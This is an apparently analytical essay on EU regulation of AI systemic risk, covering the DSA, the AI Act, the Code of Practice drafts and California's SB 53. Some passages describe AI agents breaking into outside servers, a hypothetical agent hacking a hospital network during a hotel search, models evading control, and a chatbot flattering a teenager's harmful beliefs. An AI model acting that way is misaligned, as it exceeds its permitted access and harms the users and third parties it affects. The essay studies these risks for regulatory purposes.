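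The rule on integrated systems applies regardless of who made them. If a designated search engine adds a chatbot from an unrelated start-up, the AI Office supervises that chatbot too. But a hospital whose staff use ChatGPT remains under national supervision for its own use of the system, because the hospital isn't part of OpenAI's group.

The Commission therefore now supervises ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA and supervises both the application and the model under the AI Act. It works with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, on DSA supervision, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

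Recital 32 of the Omnibus also makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing such systems. Hacker and colleagues read the Commission's earlier proposal as leaving investigations before any breach exclusively to the DSA team. The adopted recital gives the AI Office a larger role. The DSA team may ask for the Office's opinion on an "earlier or parallel" risk assessment under the AI Act, and the Office can still investigate and punish breaches afterwards. The word "parallel" suggests that lawmakers expected AI Act assessments to continue, which supports the narrow reading of Recital 118.

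The AI Office can inspect the premises of a company whose system it supervises, order the company to explain the system and make it keep documents. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. When authorities pursue the same conduct under both laws, they must take earlier final fines into account so that the total stays proportionate.

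Sharing evidence is harder. Under Recital 32, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Article 75a(8) adds a binding restriction in one direction. The AI Office may use information it collects with its new powers only for the AI Act.

If a confidential part of OpenAI's DSA assessment described an agent that had broken into another company's servers, the DSA team could not simply use that passage in an AI Act case. The AI Office could request the same facts under its own powers, but it would first have to know what to ask for. This weakens the exception in Recital 118, which depends on someone identifying the risks that the DSA doesn't cover.

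### Five risks in one product

The presumption works for some risks and fails for others. The table assumes that OpenAI has completed a DSA assessment of ChatGPT.

| Risk | Does the DSA's wording reach it? | Do the AI Act's systemic-risk duties reach it? | Does the presumption hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election falsehoods | Yes: "electoral processes" | Partly: deliberate manipulation, but perhaps not ordinary errors | Yes, for answers within ChatGPT |
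| Harm to a vulnerable user | Yes: minors and mental well-being, if the assessment includes the chat function | Doubtful | Only if the assessment includes the chat function |
| Less traffic to news sites | Yes: media pluralism | Probably not | Yes, but there is little for it to replace |
| Help with a pathogen | Yes: "public health" and "public security" | Yes | No: the DSA doesn't require the necessary tests |
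| Agent that attacks outside computers | Partly: "public security", if the attack comes from the service and is serious enough | Yes | No |

Election falsehoods are the easiest case. If 5% of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users asked it how to vote before a European election, and 1% of those received a wrong date, about 80,000 people would be misinformed. Hacker and colleagues place such errors under the DSA's protection of elections if the AI is part of a designated service. The AI Act may not cover them, because they aren't specific to advanced models, so the DSA assessment is more useful here. The DSA assessment of ChatGPT wouldn't cover a campaign that used an OpenAI model outside ChatGPT to run thousands of persuasive accounts on social networks, but those networks would have to consider the accounts in their own assessments.

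For a vulnerable user, most of the danger may lie outside search. A lonely 16-year-old might talk to ChatGPT every night and have it repeatedly agree that her friends despise her. Article 34's wording clearly fits this case, since it covers both the protection of minors and serious harm to mental well-being. But if the designation covers only search and her conversations never involve a web search, OpenAI doesn't have to assess them under Article 34.

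The AI Act is unlikely to fill this gap. A chatbot's excessive agreement with a teenager isn't the kind of strategy that the Code calls harmful manipulation. OpenAI could still identify the danger as another systemic risk, but it would have to show that the danger is specific to advanced capabilities. The scope of the designation matters more for this girl than for anyone else in the comparison.

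The effect on news sites falls almost entirely under the DSA. Suppose a local newspaper receives 100,000 visits a month from search engines. If 60% of those readers switch to ChatGPT and only one in ten of them clicks through to the article, visits fall to 46,000. This loss reduces media pluralism if the newspaper closes and nobody else reports on the town council. Otherwise it might not, since readers may still learn the facts from ChatGPT's answer.

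Article 34(1)(b) names media pluralism, so Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI to assess how its choice of sources affects publishers. Researchers will be able to check this, because designation also subjects ChatGPT to the DSA's rules on data access. AlgorithmWatch is already using those rules to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk fits this harm badly because, although lost advertising income is an effect on the market, a model doesn't need frontier capabilities to summarise an article.

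The pathogen case shows the weakness of a test based on wording alone, because Article 34 appears to include this risk. An epidemic would harm public health, a deliberate release would threaten public security, and the amateur's questions are a "use" of the service. Recital 83 illustrates the public-health category with disinformation campaigns, not weapons, but an example in a recital doesn't narrow the article.

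If that were enough for the DSA to "cover" the risk, the presumption would hold and OpenAI could argue that it had met the AI Act's duty to assess the risk. The features listed in Article 34(2), such as recommender systems, moderation and advertising, would lead an assessor to ask whether OpenAI's terms prohibit weapons questions and how well its filters enforce them, but not to compare what amateurs can do with and without the model, or to test it with its safeguards switched off. *AI Act and DSA* therefore counts a model's ability to facilitate harm among the risks that the DSA doesn't fully address. A risk should count as covered only if the DSA process could realistically detect and reduce it, and by that standard the presumption fails.

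If a ChatGPT user asks an agent to compare hotel prices and the agent breaks into a hospital's network to get faster internet access, the attack comes from the service and may threaten public security. An attack on one hotel's server would probably be too small to threaten it. Hacking also isn't "dissemination of illegal content", because the agent isn't spreading content to anyone.

Risk assessments under the DSA cover services, so even a perfect assessment of ChatGPT could have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests. The AI Act's duties also cover a model's development, so the presumption fails whether or not the damage falls under "public security".

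### A combined assessment

Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can work only if companies assess both kinds of risk together. They propose a "reciprocal risk analysis" with three parts:

- How does the AI change the risks that the DSA already covers? For ChatGPT, this would include wrong answers about voting.
- How does the service change the risks that the AI Act covers? OpenAI would test its model for help with pathogens as people actually use it, with web search and other tools.
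- Which risks arise only from the combination? An assessor would look for dangers that neither the model nor the service would create alone.

The data-filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports testing the model together with its tools. A model like theirs could pass a test of what it learned in training and still give dangerous help when built into a search engine.

Advertising could create a risk of the third kind. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the designation. Suppose a man tells a chatbot about his gambling debts, and the advertising system can use that conversation to show him advertisements for expensive loans. A test of the model wouldn't include the advertisements, and a review of the advertisements might not reveal how much people confide in the chatbot.

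Combined assessment would also change the measures a company takes. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a biased model on a platform. The developer can use more diverse training data, but the platform should also stop its recommender system from concentrating biased output on vulnerable groups, even if engagement falls.

The main objection is that this creates more work. A law-firm note on Mondaq (2026) warns that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act's. Karathanasis argues in *AI Act and DSA* that vague terms in both laws already lead companies to carry out exhaustive, expensive assessments to prove compliance rather than to prevent harm. A company that examined every pairing of the DSA's four categories with the Code's four risks would have to write up 16 pairings, including gender-based violence with radiological weapons.

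This objection is stronger for small developers than for a service with 159 million users. A combined assessment also does not have to examine every pairing. OpenAI could keep one record of its tests, incidents and safeguards and use it for both laws, in line with the "once only" principle that Karathanasis recommends for documentation. A test of ChatGPT with web search on could provide evidence about false health advice for the DSA and about pathogens for the AI Act.

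The conclusions would still have to be separate, because the Code, unlike Article 35 of the DSA, may require a developer to withhold its product. A combined score could hide poor results on pathogens behind good results on election information.

Under the Omnibus, whether both teams of officials can use the same documents depends partly on the company's consent. OpenAI could save itself work by consenting, since the teams would otherwise have to request the same facts separately. A company would have little reason to refuse if its tests had gone well, but it might accept the extra work if its agents had attacked outside computers.

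## Should one duty cover both

If the DSA and the AI Act imposed the same duty, OpenAI could write one assessment of ChatGPT instead of two. Whether they should became a practical question when the experts drafting the Code of Practice had to decide which risks the developer of an advanced model must always assess. A long list would have made the developer's duty resemble Article 34 of the DSA, while a short one would have limited it mostly to capability hazards. The drafters shortened the list twice, then partly reversed the cuts.

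### From six compulsory risks to four

The AI Office chose independent experts to lead the drafting. The European Commission published their first draft on 14 November 2024. It named six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Developers could add others, such as major accidents or mass surveillance. The drafters asked for advice on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and on intimate images made without consent.

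The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (19 December 2024) cut the list of systemic risks to five by making automated AI research part of a wider risk, the loss of human oversight. Discrimination stayed on the list, but only if it was illegal and came from the model's tendencies rather than deliberate misuse. Developers also had to consider a second group of risks, including privacy violations and sexual abuse images.

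The drafters said they chose the five risks by looking at the legal definition and at features such as irreversibility. They also asked whether a developer could meaningfully assess the risk in the model itself, and whether anyone had already shown how to do it. These practical tests favour risks that companies already study.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, went further by asking developers to commit to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to need more work. Four risks remained compulsory, and discrimination joined privacy and sexual abuse images in an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital rights organisation CDT, one reason given was that other laws, including the DSA, could address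 these risks better.

| Version | Always assessed | Discrimination | Privacy and non-consensual intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six risks | Compulsory | Privacy optional, intimate images undecided |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five risks | Compulsory if illegal | Developers must consider them |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four risks | Optional | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Four risks | Developers must examine it and decide whether it is systemic | The same as for discrimination |

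In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) protested to the responsible Commission vice-president that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". The eight signatories included the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act from four political groups and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council. They warned that a widely used model could spread extreme political positions or help a foreign government interfere in an election.

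Their legal argument was that the drafters had confused which models the law covers with which risks the developers of those models must assess. The DSA separates these questions. A platform's user numbers bring it under the systemic-risk duties, but it must then assess all four categories in Article 34, including harms that don't depend on its size. The comparison is a good policy argument but a weaker reading of the AI Act, because the letter quotes the list of protected interests in Article 3(65) and omits the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The DSA has no such requirement.

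Sixteen organisations and individuals followed with *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They feared that developers would stop investigating risks and start choosing them, and that outside evaluators would then examine only the risks a developer had chosen. They also responded to three arguments for the shorter list:

- Companies already have safety frameworks, so a Code based on these would be easy to follow. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited made no serious attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material.
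- Risks to rights arise in finished products, so the companies that build the products should deal with them. The signatories replied that these risks also depend on how a developer trains and adjusts the model.
- Systemic risks must come from high-impact capabilities. The signatories replied that the Act also covers models with an equivalent impact.

Like the lawmakers' letter, the third reply is weak because it concerns which models the Act covers. The second reply is stronger because, although an employer decides how to use recruitment software, only the model's developer can examine the training data that 500 such products may share.

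The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on the safety of advanced AI, signed the letter, so the dispute was not simply between rights groups and people who worry about catastrophes. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) reports that industry, especially foreign companies, strongly opposed strict measures on risk and repeatedly threatened not to sign the code. American officials also tried to influence the text. The companies' threats mattered because a voluntary code achieves little if the main developers reject it. The civil society groups suspected that the drafters were under "huge pressure" to win signatures.

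### A duty to look

The final Code of 10 July 2025 kept four risks that developers must assess, but also required them to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, describes these requirements in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

The developer of the recruitment model that leads employers to reject applicants from one ethnic group would have had to assess discrimination under the first draft of the Code. Under the third draft, it could have left discrimination out without looking into it. Under the final Code, it must examine the risk and record its reasoning, but it may still conclude that the bias isn't specific to advanced capabilities and assess it no further. The AI Office can challenge that written conclusion more easily than it could have challenged an omission.

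Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He also joined other members of the Parliament in accusing the Commission of allowing last-minute changes that weakened risk assessment.

Torchio and Goodger welcome the final Code because, in their view, it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. That reading is too generous, since only four of the risks are compulsory in every case. They are right that most Western developers supported the Code. Among the largest companies, only Meta refused to sign.

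### Arguments for a single duty

One economic argument for a single duty is that AI developers and online platforms can both profit from harm that falls mostly on others. Suppose that releasing a model three months early would earn its developer €50 million and add €200 million to the expected damage from cyberattacks, of which the developer would have to pay only €10 million. The developer would gain €40 million, but society as a whole, including the developer, would lose €150 million. A video app that earns advertising income from a harmful feed has a similar incentive. A few companies make such decisions for millions of people, so the law should make them take into account the damage to others.

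However, the same is true of chemical plants and airlines, which EU law regulates separately. The economic argument shows that platforms and model developers need regulation, but it doesn't show that one set of rules should cover both. Its supporters can narrow it by pointing out that inspectors know which chemicals are toxic, whereas nobody has a full list of the harms a recommender system or a language model might cause to society. On this view, the law has to make both kinds of company search for those harms. This is convincing for unfamiliar harms but less convincing for pathogens and cyberattacks, which the drafters could name in advance.

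The procedure is also much the same under both laws. A company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and answers to the Commission. A sceptic could say that a restaurant's hygiene plan follows similar steps, and that the laws differ once the company has to act. A developer that follows the Code may have to cancel a release, which Article 35 of the DSA does not clearly require of a platform.

Still, a common procedure could extend the DSA's yearly audit and the AI Act's incident reports to both kinds of company. That would be an improvement even if the standards for judging each risk stayed different.

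Another argument for a single duty is that some products involve both content and capability risks. Grok both made images and helped to spread them, and a persuasive model does most of its damage when it reaches many people. If lawmakers divided the duties strictly, a company could tell each team of officials that a risk was the other team's responsibility.

Supporters of separate duties can answer that a few unclear cases don't make a distinction useless. When a product falls in between, the law can apply both duties to it, as it now does with ChatGPT. This works as long as the duties overlap, but it fails if one law defers to another that doesn't fully cover the risk, as could happen under the third draft's reasoning about the DSA or a broad reading of Recital 118. The unclear cases are therefore a good argument for making the duties overlap, which doesn't require merging them.

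A more serious problem with separate duties is that some harms may fall under neither law. If a chatbot keeps agreeing with a lonely 16-year-old that her friends despise her, for example, the harm to her may fall outside both. Nobody would then have a duty to assess the systemic risk to her and others like her.

Lawmakers can fill such gaps one at a time, as they did with the ban on nudification tools. That ban is clearer than any general duty, and a company can't escape it by arguing about the meaning of "systemic". But it took effect eleven months after Grok produced millions of images. A general duty is supposed to make companies find a problem before lawmakers hear of it. This is the best argument for a single duty, but it supports only a common duty to search, because a company could look for every kind of harm and still judge eating disorders and epidemics by different standards.

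### Arguments for two duties

Dissemination harms and capability hazards have different causes, so assessing them requires different evidence. Researchers can sample posts to find out how common false claims are, but they have to test a model to learn whether it helps an amateur grow a virus. Instructions that covered both might be too vague to help anyone.

This argument is weak because the evidence needed varies just as much within each law. Under the DSA, a company may need medical data, toy safety tests and counts of fake accounts, while the Code's four risks call for laboratory trials, simulated networks and experiments on persuasion. If each kind of evidence needed its own duty, there would be dozens of duties.

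Supporters can rightly reply that the most important difference is whether a company can learn from harm as it happens or must prevent it the first time, but this difference doesn't match the boundary between the two laws. A marketplace can't wait for data on bombings before it removes listings for explosives, while the developer of a recruitment model can measure bias and correct it gradually.

The remedies differ as well. A platform that halves the reach of false posts does some good even if its rivals do nothing, whereas a determined attacker can ignore four well-protected models and use a fifth that is poorly protected. The explosives and the recruitment model are again exceptions, so lawmakers shouldn't decide on remedies by company type alone. Still, if each company chooses measures that suit its own circumstances, an attacker will look for the one with the weakest measures. Such risks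 need a common minimum standard, which neither law yet provides in full, since developers that follow the Code define their own risk tiers.

Limited attention is another reason for separate duties. A developer that has to write up thirty risks may examine none of them well, and officials, who are already stretched, may overlook the page about pathogens. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to recruit more technical experts and contrast it with the UK's AISI, which they report has 250 employees.

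Testing for discrimination need not take attention away from graver risks, because the statistician who tests for hiring bias would not otherwise be testing whether a model helps with viruses. The managers who approve a release and the officials who read the assessment do have limited time, but they could deal with the gravest risks first and spend less time on the others. The Code already allows a developer to use a less advanced method if that is enough to rule out a systemic risk conclusively. Ranking the risks is therefore a better response to limited attention than leaving discrimination out.

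The two laws also differ in how much risk they allow, since only the Code requires a company to stop at a limit set in advance. A supporter of a single duty could argue that proportionality already accounts for this. If a model were likely to cause an epidemic, the proportionate response would be to cancel its release, so no separate standard would be needed.

Proportionality works well only when a company can estimate both the harms and the benefits. The middle half of forecasters' estimates of a human-caused epidemic spanned a factor of 200, so a developer could justify almost any decision by picking a convenient figure. It would have less room to do this if it set a limit before seeing the test results. But a fixed limit would be too crude for the video app, which can measure how many people its feed harms and how many its videos help. A single standard would therefore probably be too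 loose for the pathogen or too rigid for the feed. This is the most convincing argument for two duties, and it is compatible with a common duty to search.

### The delegation argument

EU constitutional law may limit who can decide how much risk is too much. Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, argues that the DSA and the AI Act share a flawed regulatory model. Both laws protect vague public interests and leave companies to interpret them under the Commission's supervision. If this breaches the EU treaties, merging the two duties wouldn't fix the breach.

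The argument relies on a 1958 judgment against the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission. The High Authority had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian company, challenged its bill and won. Under the Meroni doctrine, an institution may delegate clearly defined powers that judges can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to choose between competing policy aims.

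Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves the "essential elements" of a law to the legislature. In 2012 the Court of Justice applied a similar rule to Council measures that let border guards seize ships and detain the people on board. The Court found that these powers interfered so seriously with fundamental rights that the legislature had to decide on them.

Palumbo draws three signs of a political choice from the case law: it gives concrete form to a law's central aims, weighs conflicting interests on a controversial question, or permits serious restrictions of fundamental rights. Suppose a social network finds lawful posts claiming that the next election will be rigged. It must decide what healthy "civic discourse" requires, whether the posts threaten it, and whether to demote them. This decision has all three features, and there is no objective test of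 whether it is right. The Commission also makes a political choice when it accepts or rejects the network's answer.

One objection is that the legislature did decide, since it wrote the duties into the regulation and required measures to be proportionate. Palumbo replies that proportionality is too flexible to guide anyone, because the more serious a company thinks a risk is, the more it can restrict. A company could defend removing the election posts, labelling them or doing nothing.

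A harder objection is that lawmakers may not have delegated anything. Networks ranked political posts long before the DSA, and nobody called this an exercise of public power. In *Meroni*, a public authority gave away its own powers, whereas Article 34 limits a power that companies already had. This objection is convincing when a company would have made the same choice without the law, but less so when it demotes lawful posts for fear of a fine, because the state is then restricting speech through the company. Palumbo (2025) gives a shorter version of the argument in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, adding that it becomes hard to hold anyone accountable when a private company acts on official expectations.

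How often this happens depends on how the courts read the DSA. Palumbo acknowledges a narrower interpretation, under which Articles 34 and 35 can't require platforms to newly restrict particular kinds of lawful content. Measures like switching off autoplay would be much less of a constitutional problem. The Court of Justice has never applied the doctrine to this kind of regulation, so the argument that the model is unlawful is serious but unsettled.

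### Does it apply to weapons?

Palumbo finds the problem with restrictions on rights "more evident" under the DSA. Palumbo's example for the AI Act is a model that works like a search engine and controls what information people can find. Palumbo doesn't examine weapons risks, where the argument seems weaker. People disagree about what healthy civic discourse looks like, but almost everyone agrees that an epidemic is bad, and criminal law already forbids starting one. Researchers can also test whether a model helps an amateur make a weapon, although the results so far are imprecise. Judges could check a developer's work against these tests much more easily than a social network's view of democracy.

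Part of the problem remains, because deciding that something is harmful is easier than deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose a model would speed up vaccine research but add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Laboratory tests can't settle whether to release it, because the decision involves competing interests. A developer that follows the Code makes this choice when it sets its risk tiers and safety margin. If the developer makes the model refuse questions about viruses, it also restricts what students and scientists can learn.

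For weapons, the political choice is mostly about how much risk is acceptable. Lawmakers could make that choice themselves fairly easily by setting a maximum risk or a minimum safety margin in law. It would be much harder to write a legal definition of healthy civic discourse that people of different political views would accept.

The drafting of the Code raises the same constitutional issue. In a footnote, Benifei and colleagues cite the border guard case to argue that only the legislature may settle a law's essential rules, so a code of practice can't narrow the AI Act. Palumbo worries that the lawmakers left too much open, while Benifei and colleagues worry that the drafters settled it in the wrong way. The AI Office seems to have seen the difficulty, because in a note in the European Commission's second draft it called systemic risk a fundamental notion that needs a uniform interpretation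 for every provider, and suggested that the lists of risks might belong in official guidelines.

The lawmakers' constitutional argument is weaker than it looks, because a voluntary code can't change Article 3(65). The third draft acknowledged that developers must assess systemic risks even if the Code has no specific measure for those risks. But a developer that follows an officially approved code will reasonably expect to be legally safe, so the drafters' choices have more influence than the Code's legal status suggests.

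### One procedure with two schedules

One alternative would combine the common duty to search with separate standards. Platforms and developers would follow the same procedure for finding risks, keeping records and reporting incidents. They would then assign each risk to one of two schedules:

- The ordinary schedule would cover harms that a company can measure and correct as they occur. It would have to track how common they are and take proportionate measures.
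- The strict schedule would cover harms that may be catastrophic or irreversible the first time. The company would have to test for them before release, and withhold the product if the risk exceeded a limit set in law.

The schedules would apply to risks rather than types of company. OpenAI would assess wrong answers about polling day under the ordinary schedule and help with pathogens under the strict one. A marketplace would assess counterfeit shoes under the ordinary schedule and explosives under the strict one. Harmful manipulation might need both, with a test of persuasive ability before release and a measure of reach afterwards.

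Companies would have an incentive to put doubtful risks in the ordinary schedule. Lawmakers could prevent some of this by naming the risks that always belong in the strict schedule, as the Code does with its four, and by letting the Commission add others. The plan would also require lawmakers to amend two regulations that companies are still learning to apply. The Commission might achieve much of the benefit sooner by publishing joint guidance and letting companies use the same records for both laws.

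Hacker and colleagues propose a smaller change, separating the definition of systemic risk from the rules on which models are covered. High-impact capabilities would still help determine which developers have duties, but a risk would no longer have to be specific to those capabilities. This would give the AI Act the structure that Benifei and colleagues thought it already had. For example, the developer of a covered recruitment model would have to assess discrimination even if an older model was just as biased.

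The proposal would close the largest gap between the definition and the interests it is supposed to protect. It would not help job applicants whom an employer rejects because of a widely used model with unremarkable capabilities, unless the Commission designated that model for its reach. It would also worsen the delegation problem, because developers would have to interpret "society as a whole" without the limit that the specificity clause now provides. It would work better alongside a short list of priority risks.

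### Laws about catastrophe alone

Unlike the EU, two American states have written laws that cover only catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

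New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments aligned it with California's definition.

These definitions settle questions that the EU laws leave open. The words "single incident" exclude the video app, even if its feed causes eating disorders in 1,000 people a year, because each person becomes ill separately. SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. That resolves much of the argument about the baseline for uplift, since a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same help. Because the legislature chose the figures, companies have less room for political choices, although they still decide how to manage the risk.

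Precise definitions can exclude serious harms. If criminals direct a model step by step while it shuts down several hospitals, the attack may fall outside SB 53's category for cyberattacks because humans oversaw it, though the Code would cover it as cyber offence. An autonomous attack that kills 40 people and causes $900 million in damage would fall below both thresholds. Neither state's definition covers election falsehoods, biased hiring or fake intimate images, so other laws must deal with them. A European version of such a definition would be a reasonable model for the strict schedule but a poor replacement for the rest of Article 34.

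### What scientists call systemic

California and New York call these risks "catastrophic", where the EU calls them "systemic". The International AI Safety Report, an international expert review of the evidence, also uses "systemic", but in almost the opposite sense to the Code. Its 2025 edition places weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of public opinion under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. It reserves "systemic" for broad effects on society, such as lost jobs, environmental damage and threats to privacy, and none of the Code's four compulsory risks is in that group. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, also led one of the working groups that drafted the Code.

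CDT cites the Safety Report's treatment of privacy and the environment as evidence that the third draft departed from an international consensus. The AI Act does require the drafters to take international approaches into account. But CDT can't rely only on how the Safety Report uses "systemic", because by that definition a pathogen wouldn't be a systemic risk either. The Safety Report sorts risks by how they arise, whereas the AI Act uses "systemic" to decide what a developer must do about them.

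The term "systemic risks" can still mislead people. An economist who reads that a developer has assessed them might expect a chapter on employment, when the chapter is about nerve agents. If the EU adopted two schedules, it could follow the American states and call the risks in the strict one "catastrophic". A platform's report on teenagers' sleep and a developer's report on pathogens would then have different titles.
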